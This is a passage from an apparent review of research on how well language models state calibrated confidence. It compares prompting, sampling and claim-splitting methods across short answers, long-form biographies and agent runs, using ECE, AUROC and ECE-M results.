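In the same year, Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic about this approach. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna (a small open chat model) on eight datasets, mostly requiring reasoning or expertise: two on mathematics problems, two on dates and object counting, two on common sense, one on professional law and one on business ethics. Every question had a single right answer. In their basic prompt, they asked for the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation.

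The models nearly always stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not they were right. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. Telling ChatGPT that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made almost no difference. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.274 with one prompt and 0.281 with the other.

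With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 over the eight datasets and an average AUROC of 0.551, barely better than chance. GPT-4 did better, with an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627. On professional law, the AUROC was 0.505 for GPT-3.5 and 0.609 for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5's confidence was almost no help in spotting its legal errors.

Xiong and colleagues then tried to improve the results by changing the prompt, how they sampled several replies, and the rule for combining those replies into one figure. Besides the basic prompt, they tried asking the model to reason before answering, to judge a proposed answer in a separate chat, to give a confidence for each step, and to give several guesses, using the prompt of Tian and colleagues. No prompt was best throughout. Judging the answer in a separate chat helped GPT-4 most consistently, and asking for several guesses helped GPT-3.5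 most.

Some of the apparent improvement in calibration reflected higher accuracy more than better confidence estimates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reasoning before answering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80%. Its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10 because its accuracy was now closer to its stated confidence, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. With the same prompt, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems and stated 100% confidence every time. That gives an ECE of 0.064, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

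### Multiplying the confidence of each step

The step-by-step confidence prompt deserves a closer look, because it is an early attempt to put more than one probability into a reply. The model divides its solution into steps and states a confidence for each one. Xiong and colleagues multiply these to get the confidence in the final answer:

C = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ.

If each figure is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, multiplying the figures gives the chance that the whole chain is free of error. Five steps at 95% each give 77%, and ten give 60%. The calculation is the same as for a biography with seven claims, but here there is only one answer to grade, and nobody checked the steps.

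The product has two weaknesses. The same solution gets a lower confidence if the model writes it out in smaller steps, and a chain with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, especially on a yes-or-no question.

In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the product helped somewhat with ranking. Its AUROC averaged 0.60 over five datasets, compared with 0.55 when the model reasoned first and then stated one overall confidence. Average ECE hardly changed, although ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.27 on professional law and rose from 0.10 to 0.22 on GSM8K.

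### Several samples and three ways to combine them

Sampling several replies made a bigger difference than any prompt. Xiong and colleagues drew five replies per question by repeating the prompt, paraphrasing the question, or adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be …". The hint tests whether the model's answer stays the same, as a confident person's would.

Asking the same question repeatedly and using the share of replies that agreed as the confidence worked best for telling right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before each answer, this method had an average AUROC of 0.730 over five datasets, compared with 0.564 for a single stated confidence. On GSM8K the AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927, probably because faulty calculations tend to end in different wrong numbers. On professional law it reached only 0.656.

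The second rule for combining replies weights each one by its stated confidence. The confidence in an answer is the sum of the confidences of the replies that gave it, divided by the sum over all replies. If three replies give 12 at 90% and two give 15 at 80%, the confidence in 12 is 2.7 / 4.3 = 63%, compared with 60% from counting alone. This raised the average AUROC a little further, to 0.745, and lowered the average ECE from 0.187 to 0.148. However, if all five replies agree, the result is 100% even if each reply's stated confidence is only 50%.

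The third rule works with several guesses per reply and discards the stated percentages altogether. It uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses, and looks for the set of probabilities that best explains those orders, assuming that answer u appears ahead of answer v with probability

P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)).

With GPT-4 on six datasets, this rule gave an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement, while the AUROC was nearly the same (0.676 and 0.669). Xiong and colleagues recommended asking for several guesses, sampling repeatedly and applying one of the last two rules as a stable choice for practitioners. The resulting figure is calculated from five replies, so it is no longer a stated confidence.

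They also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-3, whose interface still returned them. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 and token probabilities 0.605. They called this gap narrow, which is fair, but mainly because neither method performed well.

### Why the two studies read differently

The two papers' results conflict much less than their abstracts, which could leave a reader thinking that chat models were well calibrated in one study and severely overconfident in the other.

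Most of the difference comes from the questions, since a model that always states high confidence looks worse calibrated on harder ones. Xiong and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-3.5 often failed, and their basic prompt made these tasks harder by forbidding any explanation. Tian and colleagues saw the same pattern. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess in one reply, its ECE was 0.068 on trivia and 0.389 on common misconceptions.

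The two studies also use different measures. Tian and colleagues report a figure they call AUC, which is not AUROC. It is the average of the model's accuracy on its most confident 1% of answers, its most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. If confidence carried no information, this figure would equal the model's overall accuracy, so a high value may only mean that the questions were easy. GPT-3.5's score of 0.896 on TriviaQA with four guesses therefore cannot be compared with the AUROCs near 0.55 in the other study. The ECEs may not be on the same scale either, because Tian and colleagues describe the error within each bin as squared.

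The two studies also used different standards of comparison. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated confidence was better than sampling, and a method can pass that test and still be poor. Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with chance and with a perfect score.

The two studies seem to disagree about self-consistency, which did worse than stated confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration* but better in the other study. The difference in tasks may explain this. The samples in *Just Ask for Calibration* were bare guesses about facts, where a model can repeat the same error ten times. In the other study the model reasoned afresh for each sample, and reasoning errors vary more. The Brier scores on TriviaQA also suggest that self-consistency did better in *Just Ask for Calibration* than its ECE implies. Both studies found that the several-guesses prompt improves calibration. On professional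 law it lowered GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.443 to 0.167, but the AUROC was still only 0.589.

Both studies used only questions with one answer. Tian and colleagues left longer text to future work, and Xiong and colleagues similarly left summarisation and open-ended questions.

The 2023 scores come from models that have since been replaced, so they don't measure the calibration of current systems. Researchers still use the prompts from that year as baselines.

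### Words or numbers

Tian and colleagues concluded that models can express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. Their tables support this less clearly than that conclusion suggests. When both prompts asked for a single guess in a single reply, GPT-3.5 had a lower ECE with phrases, converted to probabilities using the survey, than with numbers on all three datasets. GPT-4 had a lower ECE with phrases on two of the three. Numbers did better than phrases when the numerical prompt asked for four guesses, but the phrase prompt asked for only one.

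Confidence expressed in words also has to be converted to numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites half a century of research in which people attached widely varying numbers to the same expression, although five common expressions, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", are stable enough to serve as a standard scale. Models may not use the words as people do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the values people give to 115 expressions and used them to score the phrases of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on GSM8K. Duan, Liu and colleagues propose a refined form of the held-out mapping from 2023. It fits a value for each phrase to the model's record of right and wrong answers, and keeps the values of similar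 phrases close together so that rare phrases do not get erratic values.

Hedging from a fixed list is unnatural, and later work let models choose their own words. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked ten models factual questions and limited each answer to one sentence. They tried the question alone, the question with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and a request for a score from 0 to 100. A small language model, trained on human ratings of how confident a sentence sounds, turned the hedges into numbers. The table shows five of the models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

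| Model | Plain question: ECE | Plain question: AUROC | Told to hedge: ECE | Told to hedge: AUROC | Score 0–100: ECE | Score 0–100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

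When the models were given no instruction, the tone of an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. When they were given one, hedging had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the numerical score for seven of the ten models, and a higher AUROC for five. The better method depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 did far better expressing confidence in words, and GPT-5 did far better in numbers.

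Two details of the method may make hedging look somewhat better than it is. The AUROC calculation treats a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of the gain may come from models declining questions they would have got wrong. Tao, Yeh and colleagues also collected 50,000 ratings for the conversion but kept only the 12,762 that lay close to the average for their level of confidence, and they tested the converter on sentences with at least three such ratings. Ordinary readers agree less about what a hedge means, and the researchers note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

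An earlier study from the same group, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), found stronger support for verbal hedging. Across 80 models and a large set of multiple-choice questions, free hedging beat both stated numbers and token probabilities by roughly 10% on average in ECE and AUROC. Another language model rated how uncertain each reply sounded, and the group had checked its ratings only on a small scale. That model also tended to rate replies that ignored the instructions as uncertain. Small models produced many such replies, and many were wrong, which raised the score for hedging even though the replies didn't really hedge.

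Fixed lists have not done so well. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) repeated the 2023 phrase prompt on four newer models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a fixed value for each phrase. Over three datasets, its average AUROC was 0.70, against 0.75 for two guesses with numbers, and its ECE was 0.25 against 0.21. Averaging over five samples improved both and narrowed the difference in AUROC. A converter that reads the whole sentence seems to recover more than a table with one value per phrase, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

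The largest gap in favour of words comes from a single small model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories. In one, a stamp is hidden in one of three cases, and the story rules out only one of them. Asked whether the stamp was in a particular one of the other two, the model should have written "might be". It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such stories when it answered in words, and in 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as certain, but the prompt made the model write its score without first giving an answer, so a 5 could have meant that the model was correctly sure the question had no definite answer.

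## Why the methods stopped at short answers, 2024

Methods from 2020 to 2023 attach one confidence to one answer. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to train a model to write whole paragraphs with calibrated statements of confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, they wrote that earlier methods are "restricted to classification or short outputs" and so cannot calibrate the many claims in a long text. The methods they listed include the BlenderBot calibrator, CalibratedMath, P(True), semantic uncertainty and the 2023 methods of prompting a model for a probability.

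Band and colleagues are right that earlier methods stopped at short answers, and they come close to the real reason when they write that a text with many claims has neither a single confidence nor a single correctness. In the earlier experiments, each reply got a single verdict. Another of their explanations, that earlier work on stating uncertainty dealt with small, closed sets of possible responses, is inaccurate. This is true of multiple-choice tests, but a trivia question accepts any string of words, and CalibratedMath let GPT-3 name any prime below 208.

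Five obstacles confined the methods to short answers. Two concern what confidence in a paragraph would mean. A paragraph has no single event for the probability to refer to, and readers can interpret a single number beside it in more than one way. The other three are practical. Checking a paragraph takes much more work than checking a trivia answer, researchers usually prompted models for one guess and one number, and the training labels came from large sets of similar questions.

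### What the probability refers to

Calibration requires an event that either happens or does not. For a subtraction problem, the event is that the answer is right. A request for a biography does not define such an event, because the user has asked for a text rather than an answer to a question.

A model could state its confidence that every claim in a biography is true, that at least nine-tenths of the claims are true, or that the biography gets the person's profession right. Each of these statements is true or false, so a model could be calibrated about any of them. But there are many such statements, with very different probabilities, and the text doesn't indicate which one a reader cares about.

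The strictest choice, that every claim is true, is simple, but it becomes less useful as the text gets longer. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the errors are independent, a text of 30 claims is free of errors only 4% of the time. A model that wrote "4%" under every such text would be well calibrated, but its readers would learn only that long texts usually contain a mistake. The figure also doesn't distinguish a text with one wrong date from one that is wrong throughout.

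A looser choice is to count a text as correct if it contains the right answer to a given question. The BlenderBot study did this, and it works when the experimenter has a question in mind. But Band and colleagues note that a long text answers many possible questions, which different readers may ask later.

People also want more than truth from a long answer. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists factuality, coherence, clarity and comprehensiveness among the qualities that evaluators judge. Unlike a trivia answer, a long answer can leave out something important without saying anything false. A politician's biography that omits their time in office, for example, may contain no false claims, but few people would call it a correct answer.

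### Ten claims at 90%

Even if the only question is whether claims are true, the probabilities of the separate claims don't determine the probability that all of them are true. Suppose a model writes ten claims, gives each a 90% chance of being true, and is perfectly calibrated. The chance that all ten are true depends on how the claims are related, although the expected number of true claims is 10 × 0.9 = 9 regardless.

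| How the errors occur | Expected true claims | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is false every time, and each is equally likely to be the false one | 9 | 0% |
| Each claim is true or false independently of the others | 9 | 35% |
| The ten claims are either all true or all false | 9 | 90% |

The middle figure is 0.9¹⁰, the same calculation that gave 48% for seven claims. The other two are the limits of what is possible. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, prove the general rule for m claims with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ:

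max{0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)} ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of the pᵢ.

The upper limit holds because ten claims cannot all be true more often than the least likely one is. The lower limit comes from adding the chances of error. Each claim is false 10% of the time, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 10 × 10% = 100%. The chance that all ten are true is therefore at least 0%, which is uninformative.

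The range of possible values for the chance that a whole paragraph is correct narrows only when every claim is close to certain. With ten claims at 99% each, the chance that all are true must lie between 90% and 99%. With ten claims at 90% each, even a reader who has the correct probability for every claim knows only that the chance is between 0% and 90%.

This is a limit in principle, because better calibration of the separate claims would not remove it. The claims themselves can still be calibrated. In all three rows of the table, a model that assigns 90% confidence to each claim is right 90% of the time.

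### Two meanings of one number

Huang and colleagues point out that a reader could interpret a model's "90%" under a paragraph in two ways. It could mean a 90% chance that the whole paragraph is correct, or certainty that 90% of it is correct. The last row of the table matches the first meaning, because the whole paragraph is right nine times in ten. The first row matches the second meaning, because nine claims in ten are right every time.

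The reply can't be scored without deciding what the number meant, because the two meanings can lead to opposite scores. Suppose the model states 90% and a checker finds that nine of the ten claims are true. If the number was the chance that everything is correct, the outcome is 0 and the Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible. If the number was the share of claims that are correct, it matches the actual share and the squared error is zero.

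The right decision depends on the reader. An editor who will publish the paragraph only if it has no errors needs the chance that every claim is correct, which ranges from 0% to 90% in the table. A student who will remember one random claim needs only the expected share of correct claims, which is 90% in every row.

Huang and colleagues criticize both meanings of confidence. The first ignores partial correctness, while the second estimates how good the answer is but doesn't show how sure the model is of that estimate. They propose that the model assign a probability to each level of correctness instead of giving a single number, and they introduce new metrics for scoring these probabilities.

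A better prompt would remove the part of this ambiguity that comes from careless wording. An experimenter can ask "What is the probability that every claim above is true?" or "What share of these claims do you expect to be true?" and score the reply accordingly. But no single number answers both questions, and the reader can't tell from either answer which claim to check.

### The cost of marking a paragraph

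Calibration experiments need thousands of answers marked right or wrong. A short program can grade arithmetic answers. Trivia datasets come with reference answers, so one only has to check whether the model's answer matches.

Even answers a few words long were hard to grade. Tian and colleagues needed a language model to judge them, because exact matching would have marked many right answers wrong. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's judgments differed so often from a human evaluator's that the researchers used GPT-4 for that dataset.

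A paragraph-length answer usually has no reference text to grade it against. Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of automatic grader, GPT-4 and dataset-specific metrics, with human judgement. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with human grades, against 0.48 for the dataset's own metric. GPT-4 also agreed more closely with humans on two of the other three datasets. The exception was QAMPARI, where each answer is a list of names that a program can check against a reference list.

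GPT-4's grades have known faults, including a preference for longer answers. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that people agree less as a task becomes more subjective, so there is less of a consensus for any grader to match. This disagreement matters less for factual biographies than for essays or summaries.

The alternative to grading a whole text is to check its claims one by one. Band and colleagues did this when they tested their trained model on biographies. They used another model, Claude 2, to split each text into claims, discard the subjective ones, and check the rest against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Each step can introduce mistakes. For example, Claude 2 might split a sentence badly, or the retrieval might miss the passage needed to check a claim.

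Random mistakes of this kind add noise, but mistakes that favour certain claims are worse. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) cites earlier work showing that AUROC is distorted when errors in the verdicts share a bias with the confidence scores. For instance, if a judge tends to accept claims that sound familiar, and a model states high confidence in the same claims, the model's confidence will appear to separate true claims from false ones better than it does.

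Amit and colleagues chose tasks with a single correct long answer, so that a program could mark the answers without a human or language model as judge. In one of their six main tasks, a model multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers) and writes out the result. The program marks each entry in the resulting grid as a separate unit. If the correct entry is 135, both 13 and −135 are marked wrong. The six tasks contain more than 50,000 such units.

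These experiments show that long outputs can be marked in principle, but that marking them can take a lot of work. A long output with many parts is as easy to mark as a trivia answer if someone knows in advance what each part should be. Nobody knows this for ordinary prose, because many different biographies of the same person would be acceptable. Experiments on matrices therefore don't make biographies any easier to check, and their results may not carry over to biographies.

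### One guess, one number

The simplest prompts of 2023 had room for one short guess and one probability. If a user adapted one to ask for a biography, the model would write a paragraph followed by a number, with nothing to connect the number to any particular claim.

The short-answer format was convenient because experimenters could read the replies with a simple program. Xiong and colleagues had already asked for a confidence in each step of a solution, so one reply could contain several numbers. Ordinary prose can also include a number in each sentence. In an example from Band and colleagues, their trained model writes a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing-car designer. It states 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, 50% that he designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus, and 90% that he won several design awards.

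Putting the number in the sentence removes most of the confusion about what it refers to. But the 75% covers both Ferrari and McLaren, so if Byrne worked for only one of them, a grader has to decide whether the sentence is true. Grading a whole paragraph poses the same problem on a larger scale. The biography's last sentence, about how his innovative designs helped teams succeed, has no stated confidence. A reader might take this to mean that the model has full confidence in the claim, or that it did not assess its confidence.

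### Where the training labels came from

To train a model to state its confidence, researchers need examples in which the stated confidence is appropriate. Lin and colleagues based their labels for CalibratedMath on GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions, and acknowledged that some were poor. For example, GPT-3 might get a low-confidence label for 10 × 10 = 100 because most two-digit multiplications are hard for it.

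For a claim in a biography, it is unclear which questions count as similar. Questions similar to the claim that Byrne joined a certain team in 1981 could be about dates in general, dates in engineers' careers, or facts about Byrne, and a model's accuracy might be very different in each group. Deciding which questions are similar to a whole paragraph is even harder, because a paragraph mixes many types of claims.

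Kadavath and colleagues used a more specific label, the share of 30 sampled answers to the same question that were right. But 30 sampled biographies will not contain the same claims. One might give a birthplace, another leave it out, and a third mention it in a sentence about something else. Someone has to match the claims across the samples before counting how often each one recurs.

Researchers still treat matching claims across samples as unsolved. *DECK* (2026), which sorts a model's errors by how consistent and how confident its answers are, used only questions "where one response carries one factual claim". It describes how the scheme could extend to long texts and names two open problems: matching claims across samples that paraphrase or reorder them, and attributing confidence to a claim whose wording varies between samples.

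An approximate solution already existed in 2024. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another language model merge them into one, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. They used the merged paragraphs for the first stage of their model's training. The accuracy of the counts depended on how well the paragraphs were merged, but the approach did not need a supply of interchangeable questions.

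Labels of this kind are not strictly necessary either, because a reward based on a proper scoring rule, which Lin and colleagues considered more principled, needs only a verdict on each claim. The obstacle in training, as in testing, is then getting a reliable verdict on each claim at a reasonable cost.

### Breaking the text into short questions

Tian and colleagues gave the strongest reply to this in 2023, before Band and colleagues had described the limit. They suggested that good calibration on short answers might make long texts more reliable if one broke each text into short questions. Each question would have one answer, one probability and one judgment of whether the answer was correct, so every method developed for short answers would apply, and nobody would need to define confidence in a whole paragraph.

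In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) applied 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, most of them designed for short answers, to long answers from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The methods included P(True) and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. They contrast "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", which a sentence can answer, with "Who is George Orwell?", which calls for several claims. The models answered 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions on a wider range of topics.

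GPT-4o mini first split each answer into claims. Bakman and colleagues then tried three ways of presenting a claim to a method that expects a question and an answer:

- The original question stays as it is, and the claim serves as the answer. For Orwell, the pair might be "Who is George Orwell?" and "Orwell wrote *1984*."
- The model writes a new question that the claim answers, such as "Who wrote *1984*?", and the claim again serves as the answer.
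- The model writes the new question and also answers it afresh. If the new answer agrees with the claim, the method scores the new answer. If it disagrees, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

Answering afresh generally worked best, and keeping the original question worked worst. Writing five questions for each claim and averaging the results nearly always helped. Tian and colleagues' suggestion is therefore workable, and the version closest to their description was the most successful.

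Still, the methods were worse at separating true claims from false ones in long answers than at separating right answers from wrong ones in short trivia. Bakman and colleagues scored the methods on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They report that the best single method reached 0.78 on trivia with Llama 3 and 0.77 with GPT-4o mini, and that scores dropped clearly on long answers. Some of the drop may come from claims being marked wrongly, because an automatic fact-checking procedure marked them, whereas the trivia questions had reference answers. The claims may also have been harder to judge than trivia. The experiment does not separate these causes, but splitting answers into claims has three difficulties that would remain even if every claim were marked correctly.

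#### Lost context

A claim taken out of a paragraph may not make sense on its own. "He left the team in 2005" can't be checked without a name and a team, so whoever splits the text into claims must also rewrite them. If the rewritten claim names the wrong team, the model will state its confidence in a claim it never made.

The new question can also rest on an assumption that is in doubt. Band and colleagues print another biography of Byrne, from a model trained for factual accuracy without any statements of confidence, which says that he joined the Williams team as a designer in 1981. That claim might be turned into the question "When did Rory Byrne join Williams?" A model could be fairly confident of the year on the assumption that he joined at all. "Which team did Byrne join in 1981?" tests a different part of the claim, which may be one reason several questions per claim worked better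 than one.

Amit and colleagues object that extracting a claim separates it from the text in which the model's confidence arose. When a model answers a new question in a new conversation, its confidence concerns that new answer. Kim and Kang's experiment showed how much changing the preceding text can affect token probability. But the difference may not matter to a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true, because a good estimate is useful wherever it comes from.

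#### Dependence between claims

The same biography of Byrne also says that he helped Williams win several championships and that he left the team for Ferrari in 1994. Both claims depend on his having worked for Williams, so if he never did, all three are false. Asking about each claim separately would give three probabilities but would not show this dependence.

Claims also depend on each other because a model generates each token from the text so far, including any mistakes in it. Amit and colleagues altered individual units in a long answer and observed what the model wrote next. Earlier errors led to more errors later, and the correctness of the whole preceding text mattered more than that of the units immediately before. Their tasks have a fixed structure, so the size of the effect may differ in prose.

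Dependence between claims does not bias a test of calibration on separate claims, but it makes the test less informative. Fifty biographies of ten claims each provide 500 verdicts. If the claims in each biography tended to be true or false together, those verdicts would contain little more information than 50 independent ones, and a model could look well or badly calibrated by luck.

Confidence in the whole text is much more sensitive to dependence between claims. As with the steps of a solution, multiplying the probabilities is correct if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. In the Byrne example, the model would estimate the chance that he left Williams in 1994 assuming that he had joined it. These questions are more complicated, and the model's errors could make the result depend on the order of the claims. King and colleagues instead treated the claims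 as independent. They note that if claims overlap, multiplying counts the same doubt more than once and makes the overall confidence too low. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as a direction for future work.

#### Which claims to count

Splitting a text into claims requires deciding what counts as one claim. The sentence about Williams could be one claim or three: that Byrne worked for Williams, that he was a designer there, and that he joined in 1981. If only the year is wrong, the sentence has zero true claims when counted as one claim, but two when counted as three. Bakman and colleagues had to split their texts twice because the first pass often left more than one claim in a sentence. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared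 many scoring methods and found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

Some statements don't fit the scheme. For example, both biographies describe Byrne as renowned and credit him with significant contributions to his field. Band and colleagues sensibly removed subjective claims before scoring, but this leaves part of the text unscored.

The unit also affects how much a model gains by being vague. "Byrne worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than "Byrne joined Williams in 1981", but the two count equally. Band and colleagues were surprised that an early version of their model was more accurate on biographies than a model trained specifically for accuracy. They attributed this to their model's larger share of less precise claims, which were still objective and correct.

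Weighting every claim equally can also hide serious errors. Suppose a model writes a clinical note with nine correct statements about a patient's history and one wrong diagnosis. Nine-tenths of the claims are true, but the doctor will act on the diagnosis. Splitting the note into claims does not show which one matters most, because that depends on what the reader intends to do. Band and colleagues based their approach on this point. They judge a text by how well it helps readers answer later questions.

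### The number of verdicts, not the number of words

None of these difficulties comes from length itself. The BlenderBot reply about The White Stripes and Kid Rock was very short, but it made two claims, one of them false. A long calculation or a whole program can still be judged right or wrong as a whole.

King and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which language models act as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. They collected 2,094 runs by agents based on three models, on tasks that included repairing software and operating business systems. An automatic check decided whether each run had succeeded. The record of a run contains far more text than a biography, but success is a clearly defined event, so ordinary calibration applies unchanged.

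A second model read each record and stated how likely it was that the agent had succeeded. When King and colleagues asked the model for this directly, its stated confidence was far too high. In their alternative method, a model divides success into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". A model states a confidence in each claim separately, and these figures are multiplied to give the confidence in success. The table gives the ECE for both methods, calculated using bins with roughly equal numbers of runs.

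| Tasks | Agents' success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol: asked directly | GPT-5.6 Sol: product | Qwen-3.8 27B: asked directly | Qwen-3.8 27B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 73% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Business systems | 39% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Tasks using prepared skills | 49% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

On the business tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.58 is close to the 0.61 it would have got by stating 100% every time. A model can therefore be poorly calibrated even when having one clear event to judge makes its calibration possible to measure.

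Splitting was easier here than for a biography because the task determines which claims count. Each claim must be necessary for success, and together they must be sufficient, so the chance that all of them are true is the figure the user wants. A biography has no such goal, so whoever splits it has to decide which claims to include.

Multiplying several figures below 100% always lowers the total, so using the product also helps when a model is too confident. The discrimination results suggest that this explains part of the improvement. With Qwen, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on software repair, rose from 0.60 to 0.62 on business systems, and stayed at 0.65 on the remaining tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose on all three, with the largest rise on business systems, from 0.50 to 0.67, so for that model at least, judging the claims separately did more than lower the figures.

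## Measuring confidence in a long answer, 2024–2025

Unlike an agent's software repairs, biographies and explanations have no automatic pass-or-fail check, so anyone testing a model's confidence in them must first decide what the confidence should match. Some researchers grade the whole answer on a scale and estimate the model's confidence in each grade. Others split the answer into atomic claims, check each claim, and assign it a confidence.

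### A probability for each grade

Huang and colleagues grade answers from 0 to 5 and divide by five, which gives six levels of correctness from 0 to 1. The model's confidence is a set of six probabilities, one for each level, that add up to 100%. This avoids the ambiguity of giving a whole paragraph a single "90%".

In one example, a model had to name the cities and municipalities of Basilan, a province of the Philippines, and listed seven places. Its estimated confidence was 11% for level 0.6, 78% for level 0.8 and 11% for level 1. The answer scored 0.8 against the reference list.

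Correctness can also be a probability distribution, because graders disagree and GPT-4 sometimes gives the same answer different grades. If GPT-4 grades an answer three times and gives it 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, its correctness is 0.6 with probability one-third and 0.8 with probability two-thirds.

To score calibration, Huang and colleagues extend ECE to several grades and call the result ECE-M. They treat "this answer has grade s" as an event that either happens or does not, and calculate an ordinary ECE for it. They then average over the grades, giving common grades more weight:

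ECE-M = Σₛ P(grade = s) × ECE(s).

Suppose there are only three levels, and a model has the same confidence in each of ten answers.

| Level | Model's confidence | Share of answers at this level | ECE(s) | Contribution to ECE-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |

The ECE-M is 0.14. It would have been zero if the model's confidence had been 20%, 40% and 40% for every answer, even though identical confidences cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. ECE has the same flaw. ECE-M also ignores the distance between grades, so confidence wrongly placed on 0.8 counts as much as confidence wrongly placed on 0.

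For these reasons Huang and colleagues also report the correlation between the expected grade implied by the model's confidence and the grade the answer received. A third measure, selective F1, tests how well confidence picks out answers that score above a chosen level. It favours models that write many good answers, even if their confidence is a poor guide to quality. GPT-3.5 had the highest selective F1 on all four datasets, although on ASQA its correlation was the lowest of the five models tested.

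### Self-grading and agreement between samples

The model does not write these probabilities itself. In self-grading, it grades its own answer ten times, usually with the rubric that GPT-4 uses but without the reference answer. If it gives a 4 seven times out of ten, its confidence in level 0.8 is 70%.

The alternative is to measure agreement between answers. The model answers the question ten times, and a program compares the first answer with each of the other nine, rating their similarity at a level between 0 and 1. For ASQA, similarity is the share of factual claims in the first answer that also appear in the other one, and for QAMPARI it is the share of names. The nine levels together form the confidence.

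Huang and colleagues tested both methods on ASQA, QAMPARI, ELI5 (questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations) and CNN/DailyMail (summaries of news articles). The scores are averages over GPT-3.5 and four open models. Lower is better for ECE-M, and higher is better for correlation.

| Dataset | ECE-M: self-grading | ECE-M: agreement | Correlation: self-grading | Correlation: agreement |
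|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.290 | 0.183 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| QAMPARI | 0.428 | 0.262 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ELI5 | 0.312 | 0.249 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.152 | 0.645 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Agreement did better on both measures on ASQA and QAMPARI, where the answers consist of facts that a program can compare. On ELI5, agreement had a better ECE-M and self-grading had a slightly better correlation. Self-grading did better on CNN/DailyMail. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement is harder to define for open-ended text, and two good summaries can indeed choose different points from the same article.

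The large gap in ECE-M on CNN/DailyMail is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because nearly all the summaries got a grade close to 0.8. If 87% of them got exactly 0.8 and the rest another grade, a model that gave itself a 4 every time would have an ECE-M of about 0.13, slightly better than self-grading achieved. Giving the same grade every time could not raise the correlations, which were low for both methods.

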